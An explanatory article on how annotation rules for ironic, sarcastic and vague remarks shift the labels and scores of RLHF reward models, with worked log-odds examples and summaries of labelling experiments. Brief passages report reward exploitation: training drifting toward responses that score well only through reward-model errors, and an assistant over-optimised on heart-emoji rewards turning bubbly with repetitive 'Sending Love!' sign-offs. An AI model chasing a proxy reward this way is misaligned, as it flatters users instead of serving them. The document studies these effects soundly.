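# How annotation rules for ironic and vague text shape learned preference models

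## How a label on a piece of text becomes a reward

A reward model is a program, usually a converted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train the chat assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

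Some of the text to be labeled is ironic, and some is so vague that a reader cannot tell approval from disappointment. Annotators, the people (and now sometimes language models) who attach the labels, handle these cases with an annotation convention, a written or habitual rule about which label a hard case gets. For example, one project may tell its annotators to take ironic remarks at face value, while another may tell them to mark anything unclear as neutral. The resulting labels become part of the training data and so affect the scores.

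### From judgement to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of instructions and responses. Next, they have the resulting model write several responses to each prompt, collect people's preferences among them, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores higher, subtracting a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from where it started. Without the penalty, training tends to produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

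*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common way to build a reward model, which is to replace a pretrained language model's final output layer with one that outputs a single number. Training on comparisons then adjusts the parameters. Before this training, the model may already represent a good deal about language, including irony, but it has no ranking of responses. That ranking has to come from the labels. Bista describes preference labels as "judgments made under instructions", and those instructions contain the annotation conventions.

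### Where irony and vagueness get in

One source of labels is what users write about a response. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such remarks, without any comparisons. A language model classified each user's next message, following a prompt that serves as a written annotation convention. Among the prompt's examples, "You didn't answer my question" is negative, "Okay, next question" is neutral and "Perfect answer" is positive. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, the model classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

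Even remarks without irony can need an annotation rule. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) describe a user who praised an answer and, in the same message, asked the model to continue from step 17. They treated the praise as positive feedback and the request as negative, and used a fixed order of categories to give the message a single label. Only 5 of their 443 annotated messages fell into more than one category, so the rule affected few labels in their data.

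The responses that annotators judge can also be ironic. Suppose a user asks whether to send a furious midnight email to a manager. One candidate response reads "Sure, that always ends well", and the other lists the risks. Taken literally, the first is bad advice and the second is good advice. An annotator who goes by the intended meaning sees two warnings and may well prefer the first because it is funnier. Responses can also be vague ("It depends on your situation"), so annotators need a rule for how much to penalize vagueness or when to call the pair a tie.

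The two routes differ in whether the reward model receives the labelled text. A response is part of its input, so training can in principle pick up that dry humour tends to win or lose. A user's remark only supplies the label. Peng and colleagues give their model the conversation so far, the user's request and the response, but not the remark. Even a reward model that could recognise sarcasm perfectly therefore could not correct a sarcastic remark that the convention mislabelled.

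### Irony, sarcasm, vagueness and ambiguity

Irony is the broad term. The words of an ironic text contradict how things stand, and the author leaves the real attitude for the reader to work out: "Lovely weather", in a downpour. Sarcasm is irony with a target. *iSarcasm* (2019), a dataset of tweets that come with their authors' own explanations, separates the two by whether the text is critical towards an addressee. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) likewise reports the traditional view of sarcasm as a sub-category of irony that sets out to ridicule someone or something. A chat user's version might be:

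> "Great, another answer that ignores my question"

Irony and sarcasm are hardly distinguished in practice. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022) observes that most computational linguists use the terms interchangeably, and *Sarc7* (2025) defines sarcasm as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning, which could equally define irony. The definition also fits the remark above only loosely, because only "Great" means its opposite. The rest is a complaint on any reading, so an annotator told to go by the words still has to choose which words. Some conventions do rely on vocabulary. The rubric in *WildFeedback* (2024) recognises praise by positive words such as "excellent" and "amazing", or by emojis, where they indicate enthusiasm. This approach is tempting because vocabulary is usually enough to spot positive feedback, according to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common,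 Extractable and Useful* (2024), but sarcasm is an obvious exception.

Ambiguity is a different matter. An ambiguous expression has several legitimate meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), and the reader has to find out which one applies. A driver asks "Do I turn left?" and the passenger replies "Right". That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, which keeps the word "vague" for terms with borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, though "tall" has no hidden second meaning. The same entry notes a looser sense, in which "vague" just means too general. The second remark to keep in mind is vague in both senses:

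> "Hm, okay"

It might be a borderline case of satisfaction, or it might come from a user who is quite satisfied or quite annoyed and has not bothered to say so.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but cannot settle a borderline case that way. Asking the person who wrote "Great" would almost certainly settle its label, while the person who wrote "Hm, okay" might settle it or might not have decided. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people disagree with one another, and even with themselves, about borderline cases such as whether an elevator is a vehicle. When annotators split over a vague remark, the split may therefore describe the remark accurately, and some datasets keep it as a soft label, which gives a probability for each class instead of a single verdict.

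Short remarks give readers little information. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 824 messages from conversations in which users had themselves reported which ChatGPT responses dissatisfied them, and tried to predict those reports from the user's next message. One dissatisfied user's message was the single word "SHORTER". The best classifier given only the message scored 33% on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of detection on which guessing scores 17.8%.

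### The formula for comparisons

To get from labels to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give response A the reward $r_A$ and response B the reward $r_B$. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Rewards of 3.0 and 1.2, the values in one of Bista's exercises, differ by 1.8 and give 0.86. Turning the formula round yields

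$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model, a standard tool for analysing people's choices.

The predicted preference between two texts depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves each prediction unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

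### The formula for single labels

Remarks and emoji reactions come one at a time, with no second response to compare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta from the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. A response with a heart got the label 1 and a response without one got 0, and the model estimates the probability $p$ of a heart. The reward on the Bradley-Terry scale is then the log-odds of a positive label:

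$$r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p = \sigma(r)$$

One can think of this as a comparison against an imaginary opponent whose reward is always zero.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because the sentiment is unambiguous, and they list the sentiment of the user's next message as another possible signal. Hearts largely avoid the problem of sarcasm but not that of vagueness, because only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart and the rest all count as 0. Giving silence the same label as dislike is also an annotation convention.

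### Why the model reproduces the label frequencies

In both settings developers train the model by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the label that actually occurred. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which applies the method to driving decisions, writes it out in full. For one item with label $y$ (1 or 0) and predicted probability $p$ the penalty is

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

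Confident mistakes are expensive. If the label is 0, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.92 and a prediction of 0.99 costs 4.6.

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels for some kind of response is positive. The average penalty is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p=q$, and that point is the minimum. The best prediction is therefore the label frequency, whether or not the labels are right. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same result for comparisons, where training adjusts the model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data.

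This result is a limit that real models only approach. Few responses occur twice, so in practice $q$ is a frequency over responses that the model treats as similar, and a small or briefly trained model groups responses that deserve different scores. Scores also cannot reproduce every set of comparisons. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can match all three preferences.

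Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is appropriate, and Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a light safety classifier helped only slightly.

### What a rule is worth

If the reward follows the label frequencies, then a rule that moves the frequencies moves the reward, and by an amount one can work out in advance. Take a kind of response that has drawn 100 remarks: 60 of plain praise, 35 of plain complaint and 5 like "Great, another answer that ignores my question". Annotators under an intended-meaning rule, who label a text by what its author meant, record 60 positives. Annotators under a literal rule, who label it by what the words say, record 65 if they take "Great" as their guide. The rewards are

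$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx 0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx 0.62$$

The responses are the same in both cases and so are the users' opinions. The 0.21 comes entirely from the rule.

When the share of positive labels, $q$, changes by a small amount $\delta$, the reward changes by roughly $\delta/(q(1-q))$, so relabelling a remark has a larger effect when the labels are lopsided. The first sample from Peng and colleagues had 17 negative remarks for each positive one, excluding neutral remarks. If annotators relabel one of every 17 negative remarks as positive, the log-odds of a positive label rise by 0.75, from −2.83 to −2.08.

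The number also depends on how developers calculate the score. Han and colleagues use the probability itself, so the shift from 60% to 65% adds 0.05. Peng and colleagues sort remarks into four ordered grades and use the expected grade as the reward, so moving 5 labels in 100 from the bottom grade to the top would add 0.15.

Adding the same amount to every response's score does not change the ranking. Because hearts are rare, Han and colleagues oversampled responses that had one until they made up 10% of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every response, which adds 4.7 to every log-odds and leaves the differences between responses unchanged. A rule about irony can change the ranking because it mainly affects the scores of responses that attract sarcasm, presumably the evasive and off-topic ones. Under the literal rule, responses that users mock would score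 higher relative to those that users simply accept.

How much of this gets through to the language model depends on the drift penalty. Bista gives the optimum of the final training stage as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take a response whose reward goes up by 0.21 and another whose reward stays put. The first becomes 1.24 times as likely relative to the second if $\beta$ is 1, and about 8.5 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and developers often mix several rewards. Han and colleagues gave the heart-based one a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, next to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Users of the more heavily weighted version left 28% more hearts, and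 the assistant's tone became noticeably bubblier. Pushing the heart score too far led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

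## Experiments that change the labelling instructions and retrain the model

The effect of the irony rule in the last example, 0.21 on the reward scale, was calculated from a formula. An experiment could test whether a rule affects a trained model by randomly assigning annotators to different instructions for the same texts, training a model on each set of labels and comparing the results. Researchers have come close to this design several times, first with classifiers of hate speech and rule violations, and later with reward models. None of the experiments below varied a rule about irony or vague remarks, so their results apply to such rules only by analogy.

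The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions and interface design, along with culture, expertise and fatigue, among the things that change people's preference judgements. How much instructions matter depends partly on what a project wants from its annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey and disagreement is information. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one view set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Any fixed rule for sarcasm is prescriptive, whether it has annotators judge the literal or the intended meaning.

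To show the contrast, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.20. The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. It reached 0.15, and its annotators disagreed about much the same posts as the first group.

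An impersonal question and a definition did not improve annotator agreement, and nearly all of the improvement came from the detailed guidelines. I would be surprised if a single line such as "label sarcasm by what the author meant" did much better than the question and definition.

Annotator agreement also affects the size of the reward. Suppose 70% of annotators call a response good when they go by their own views, and 95% call it good when they follow detailed guidelines. If developers train on every annotator's label, the log-odds of a "good" label rise from 0.85 to 2.94. This calculation is hypothetical, because Röttger and colleagues trained no model.

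### From changed labels to changed classifiers

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the way labels are collected similarly affects models trained on them. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed and changed only the layout of the annotation screens. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts, and three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets under each layout.

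| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

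The share of hate speech labels varies by 6.7 percentage points across layouts, or 0.32 in log-odds, which is larger than the effect of the invented irony rule. The single-screen layout produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on each of the five sets of labels and tested it on tweets held out from training. Layout affected the models less than it had affected the labels. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, ran from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. For hate speech, agreement across layouts on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.48 to 0.60 for the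 majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. This is plausibly because a model learns from many tweets, so chance differences in who labelled which tweet partly cancel out. Some of the remaining disagreement may also be ordinary noise, which can't be separated from the effect of layout because no layout had a second group of annotators for comparison.

Changing what annotators think they are deciding does more damage. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had 20 people label each one under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people marked which features were present without seeing the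 code, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any feature was marked. In the other condition, people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

The factual labels produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same answer. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Of the contentious meals, where at least 20% of the factual labels went against the majority, 63% received significantly different verdicts from the two procedures. Telling the factual group what setting the judgement was for did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

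The difference carried over to image and text classifiers. When the researchers tested models against people's direct verdicts, those trained on the factual labels found too many violations in all four settings. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, moving to a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on direct verdicts raised it by 5.5%, although results for comments varied a good deal between runs. The test favours models trained on direct verdicts because it uses the same kind of label, but a developer who wants to predict verdicts and has collected factual labels faces the same mismatch.

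Sarcasm rules look more like this case than like a change of screen. A rubric that defines praise by words such as "excellent" is a checklist with an if-then rule attached, and there is good reason to expect its labels to differ from those of annotators who are asked whether the user was satisfied. The size and even the direction of the difference could be quite unlike those for meals and dogs.

Guidelines usually include examples, which also influence what annotators write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks with questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the collected questions repeated it. In one dataset on event duration, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions. When the researchers collected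 questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. They ran both sizes of T5, another language model, on six of the benchmarks. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smaller model averaged 52.6 on questions with the pattern and 44.0 on the rest, while the larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Part of the smaller model's gap remained after training on all the questions (53.2 against 48.0), so the questions without the pattern may simply be harder. These crowdworkers were also writing text, which preference annotators rarely do. Still, a guideline that illustrates sarcasm only with remarks beginning "Great, another" may well teach annotators to look for those words.

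### Changing how people state preferences

These classifiers were small by present standards, and they predicted categories. Work on reward models began by varying how annotators were asked to judge responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single chat model responses from 1 to 7, as well as choices between pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed. When they converted the ratings into choices by comparing scores, the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5, which supplied the training labels.

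Much of this disagreement is about when to call two responses equal, which a convention for hard cases has to settle. In the human data, the rating favoured one response and the direct choice favoured the other in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, the chat model wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked its favourite. Human judges then compared the picks with the responses of an older OpenAI model. Picks from the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and those from the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for a response drawn at random. When the judges rated responses singly, the model trained on ratings did better, with a gain of 5.0 points over the random response, compared with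 4.3 for the model trained on choices. Under each way of judging, the better reward model was the one whose training labels had the same format.

The two reward models also differed in their training formula and in how they handled ties, which the choice-based model had to discard. A further run converted the ratings into choices before training and produced the same pattern, so the formula probably does not explain it.

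The most direct experiments on instructions use a delivery game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the game's scoring and asked which of two short drives they preferred. Participants could judge a drive by the points it collected or by how close it came to the best possible play. These criteria can conflict, since a vehicle can collect points while heading the wrong way. Because the researchers had set the scoring themselves, they could check the learned reward against the true one, which nobody can do for the quality of a chat response.

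In one experiment, researchers trained ten people to judge by points and ten to judge by quality of play, and compared them with a control group of ten. All three groups judged the same pairs. Both trained groups followed their criterion significantly more closely than the control group did. Rewards learned from the quality-of-play answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers, but rewards learned from the points answers did comparatively poorly. Annotators can follow an instruction faithfully and still produce a worse reward, which is a reason not to judge a labelling convention only by how closely annotators follow it.

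Other variants were less reliable. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some criteria and settings but not others. When participants learned a criterion in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler points criterion carried over, and the researchers suspect that the harder one exhausted people. They also note that the two criteria largely coincide when people compare single responses from a language model, so the sizes of these effects do not transfer to chat assistants.

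### Whether a clearer protocol improves a reward model

For language models, the closest evidence is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs and credit much of the models' success to a strict annotation protocol. For each pair, language models first drafted a description of the task, the qualities a good response should have and a guideline for that pair. Annotators worked from this material and made the final judgement themselves, but they had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code.

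To see which part of the protocol helped, the team started with a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 and trained it separately on labels produced in three ways. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they had the descriptions and guidelines, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol.

This design does not isolate the effect of the protocol. The annotators labelled a different subset of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on these subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The difference between the bare condition and the one with guidelines was 0.7 points, barely more than that. The larger step, of 2.1 points, came when annotators also gained search engines and language-model assistants, so it combined clearer rules with better tools. The same people also worked under all three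 conditions, so practice may have affected the results.

A second comparison suggests that the tools matter mainly for questions of fact. Liu and colleagues had several kinds of annotator relabel pairs that people had already verified, and measured agreement with the verified labels:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
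| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples added | 93% | 84% |

Adding language models to human annotation raised scores by 6 points on objective pairs and 1 point on subjective ones. An annotator can look up a date, but not whether a user would enjoy a dry joke. The verified labels came from much the same protocol, so the highest scores partly reflect that similarity and should not be read as accuracy.

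The protocol also avoided many of the hard cases. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, and the team discarded any pair on which an annotator could not decide. In one common kind of discarded pair, the user asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their constrained approach may miss minority preferences. They also mention early experiments in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, though they consider this finding under-studied. If the finding is correct, combining data labelled under a literal rule with data labelled under an intended-meaning rule could be worse than using either alone.

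A cleaner test would change one rule and keep everything else the same. This is difficult with most datasets because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, annotators do not record which guideline they used for each item. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. A developer with such records could find the items labelled under the sarcasm rule, relabel only those items under a different rule, and retrain the reward model.

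## Labelling irony by its words, its author's intent or its readers' impression

A developer who wants to relabel only the sarcastic remarks must first decide whether the new label describes a remark's words, its author's intent or its readers' impression. In *iSarcasm*, a dataset in which people explain their own tweets, one tweet thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing in Edinburgh and adds "You did not disappoint!" Its author explained that the writer had berated them at the signing and accused them of lying about a flight they had to catch. The tweet's words are praise, but its author meant them as a complaint. A stranger would probably read it as a fan's thank-you, while a friend who knew the story would not.

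An annotation rule can record what the words literally say, what the author meant or what readers take the text to mean. If an annoyed customer writes "Great", a literal rule would record praise and an intended-meaning rule would record a complaint. A rule based on readers' impressions would accept that readers differ. In practice, most annotators see only the text, so when their guidelines ask for the author's meaning, they can supply only an observer label, which is their own impression of that meaning. An author label would be better, but few companies would want to ask an annoyed customer whether the comment was sincere.

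### How the wording of a question selects a target

Many projects give annotators no rule for sarcasm. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) describes the usual task, in which annotators mark a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and lists sarcasm among the kinds of sentence that leave them unsure. This is partly because a sarcastic speaker can have two attitudes at once. Someone who mocks a politician dislikes the politician but may enjoy the mockery, so an annotator could justify either "positive" or "negative".

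Mohammad proposes two questionnaires. The simple one has one question, "What kind of language is the speaker using?" Annotators choose among positive language, negative language, sarcasm or mockery, a mixture of positive and negative, and neither. The question is about the words, and Mohammad adds a note that annotators should ignore their own views, so "Evolution makes no sense" counts as negative language whatever the annotator thinks of evolution.

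Because sarcasm has its own answer, annotators don't have to label a remark like "Great, another answer that ignores my question" as positive or negative. Whoever uses the labels can decide later whether to count such remarks as negative or treat them separately. Annotators still have to guess the author's intent to recognise sarcasm, so the questionnaire doesn't label text purely by its words. Another note advises annotators to pick the answer that most people would agree with, which also brings in the readers' impression.

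In the longer questionnaire, annotators describe the speaker's emotional state, name the main target of the opinion, judge the speaker's attitude to that target and say how most people feel about it. The attitude question labels the text by its author's intent. Its "negative" answer explicitly covers speakers who are mocking the target or being sarcastic about it. For the remark above, the target is the assistant's answer and the attitude is negative. The emotional-state question can produce a positive label for the same text if the speaker is in a good mood. A developer who trained on the emotional-state labels would reward some of the mocked answers, even if every annotator had understood the joke.

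This precision makes annotation harder. Mohammad expects crowdworkers to have trouble distinguishing the questions about state, attitude and public feeling, and recommends training them on a few examples first. The target can also be hard to identify. In "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed", the speaker is pleased about the exposure and hostile to the lies, and probably to Hillary. A chat user's "Great" could be about the last answer, the assistant in general or the whole afternoon.

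### How the literal rule can favour the worse response

In the earlier example of 100 remarks, the literal rule raised one kind of response by 0.21, but it can also reverse the order of two responses. The percentages below are invented to show how. The last two columns give the share of remarks labelled positive under each rule.

| | Sincere praise | Ironic praise | Open complaint | Positive by intent | Positive by words |
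|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 45% | 2% | 53% | 45% | 47% |
| Response Y | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

A reward model that reproduces the label frequencies assigns each response the log-odds of a positive label. Under the intended-meaning rule, X gets −0.20 and Y gets −0.85, so X leads by 0.65. Under the literal rule, X gets −0.12 and Y gets 0, so Y leads by 0.12 even though fewer users liked it and every annotator applied the rule correctly.

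Write $s$ for the share of sincere praise and $i$ for the share of ironic praise. The literal rule records $s+i$ as positive, so Y overtakes X whenever

$$i_Y - i_X > s_X - s_Y$$

In the example, the difference in irony is 18 points and the difference in sincere praise is 15.

Random mistakes behave differently. Suppose annotators flip each label with probability $e$, regardless of what it is attached to. If the true share of positive remarks is $p$, the recorded share is

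$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $e=0.1$, X falls on 46% and Y on 34%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. As long as $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive and a larger $p$ always gives a larger $p'$. Careless annotators therefore reduce the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses without changing which response scores higher.

One might think that the literal rule does more harm because its errors all go in one direction, from negative to positive. That alone isn't enough. Let $f$ be the share of dissatisfied users who phrase their complaint as praise. The literal rule then records

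$$p' = p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-f)\,p$$

If $f$ were the same for every response, this too would keep the order. In the example, $f$ is about 4% for X (2 out of 55) and about 29% for Y (20 out of 70). The order reverses only because users, besides disliking Y more than X, also mock it more readily. That seems plausible for chat assistants, since a confident wrong answer invites more mockery than an honest "I don't know". It is still a guess, because the sarcasm studies discussed below use tweets, forum posts and imagined conversations, and give no rates for different kinds of chatbot response.

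Collecting more labels makes the problem worse. With 100 remarks per response, chance variation is large, and the literal rule puts Y ahead slightly less than two-thirds of the time. With 10,000, it does so almost every time.

The literal rule labels some irony correctly, because the words and the intent are both positive or both negative. A linguist sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* into types. In 324 cases of sarcasm and 245 of irony, the words contradicted the state of affairs. The rest were 82 cases of satire, 64 overstatements, 50 rhetorical questions and 12 understatements. One overstatement describes running into old schoolmates at a vape shop as the worst part of giving up cigarettes. The author's feeling is negative, as the words suggest, but milder.

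Bosco, Anselma and colleagues, in *Guidelines for the Annotation of Irony*, list euphemism among the devices that can trigger irony. In their example, someone calls a proposal for nuclear war "a tiny bit excessive". A literal annotator would record mild disapproval and get only the strength wrong. The $i$ in the formula should therefore count only irony that changes the sign. The overall rate of sarcasm in a dataset will overstate the problem. Affectionate insults, where users abuse an answer they love, push the score the other way.

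### How often readers miss what the author meant

The intended-meaning rule avoids this bias only as far as annotators can recognise irony. *iSarcasm* tests whether they can. The researchers asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones from their past posts. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it plainly, and a linguist threw out tweets whose explanation made no sense. Three other people then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the researchers took the majority answer. They chose readers of the same gender and country to limit cultural differences.

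They also compared readers' labels with hashtags, a kind of author label that takes less work to collect. An older dataset, named Riloff after its first author, began with 3,200 tweets, half of which carried #sarcasm or #sarcastic. Its creators removed the tags before showing the tweets to annotators. By the time of the comparison, only 1,832 were still available.

| Author's signal | Readers' label: sarcastic | Readers' label: not sarcastic |
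|---|---|---|
| *iSarcasm*: author calls it sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| *iSarcasm*: author calls it non-sarcastic | 50 | 322 |
| Riloff: tweet had a sarcasm hashtag | 345 | 486 |
| Riloff: tweet had no such hashtag | 26 | 975 |

In *iSarcasm*, readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%) and saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 tweets that were not meant sarcastically (13%). Because non-sarcastic tweets were much more common, those 50 made up 45% of the tweets readers called sarcastic. That percentage rises as sarcasm becomes rarer. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, cite earlier work that puts sarcasm's usual share at 8–12%. At 10%, with the same error rates, 63% of the tweets readers called sarcastic would not have been meant that way.

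The readers also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39 for each pair. *iSarcasm* concludes that nobody should trust third-party labels for sarcasm, which is stronger than the figures support. The kappa between the readers' majority and the tweets' authors, calculated from the table, is 0.51, so the majority agreed with the authors better than any two readers agreed with each other. The readers also saw each tweet on its own. An annotator who can scroll up and see that the assistant ignored the question has more evidence of whether a remark is sarcastic.

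Even readers this unreliable would rank X and Y correctly in the example above. Suppose annotators following the intended-meaning rule miss 30% of the ironic praise and mistake 13% of the sincere praise for sarcasm. They would record about 40% positive remarks for X and 32% for Y, which puts X ahead but halves the true gap. With the same 13% error on sincere praise, they would need to catch just over a quarter of the ironic praise to keep X ahead. This assumes they spot irony equally well in remarks about both responses. If irony about Y is harder to spot, some of the bias returns.

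In the Riloff data, readers labelled 58% of the hashtagged tweets as not sarcastic, nearly twice the miss rate in *iSarcasm*. They almost never saw sarcasm in tweets without the tag. Some of the tagged tweets may not have been sarcastic at all, since a person can write that #sarcasm annoys them. People may also add the tag when they suspect the words alone will mislead, so removing it would leave annotators with the hardest cases. None of the tweets in *iSarcasm* carried such a tag, so the two miss rates apply to different kinds of sarcasm. A chat user's remarks are presumably more like the untagged kind.

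Language models that act as annotators can also rely on the literal wording. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system in which separate agents score a text's literal meaning, what social norms would lead one to expect, and whether the speaker intends sarcasm. One sarcastic text it missed calls a publication truly charming and "Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." Literal meaning and social expectation both scored 0.80, while sarcastic intent scored 0.10. Nothing in the text contradicts anything else in it. In cases like this one, an instruction to label by intent produces the same label as the literal rule.

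### What a model needs to know to predict intent

If readers lack information about the author, a model with that information might do better. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, tested this with models that were given only an author's earlier tweets, not the tweet to be classified. They used 701 of the Riloff tweets and trained the models once on the readers' labels and once on labels derived from the hashtags.

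The F-score, which combines the share of sarcastic tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are labelled sarcastic, ran from 0.46 to 0.55 on the readers' labels and from 0.77 to 0.83 on the hashtag labels. The texts and models were the same, and only what the labels recorded had changed. Oprea and Magdy conclude that people's history predicts when they mean to be sarcastic but not when others will notice.

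Part of the jump comes from the different shares of tweets labelled sarcastic, which were 58% by hashtag and only 27% by readers. If the F-score refers to the sarcastic class, a model that labelled every tweet sarcastic would score 0.73 on the hashtag labels and 0.43 on the readers'. The test set also had only 62 tweets. The result on a second dataset, of 27,177 tweets with hashtag labels, is more convincing. The best model given only the author's history scored 0.922, compared with 0.863 for an existing model that used the tweet itself.

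Reward models usually receive the conversation and the response but no record of how the user tends to talk, so any part of an intent label that depends on the user's habits is effectively noise. For example, "Great" is labelled ironic when it comes from a habitually sarcastic user and sincere when it comes from a sincere one, and the model has to average over both.

Jang and Frassinelli compared author and reader labels more cleanly by collecting both for the same texts. Their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has 7,040 short replies to imagined situations. In one, a friend called Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday, although you own no plants. One person replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

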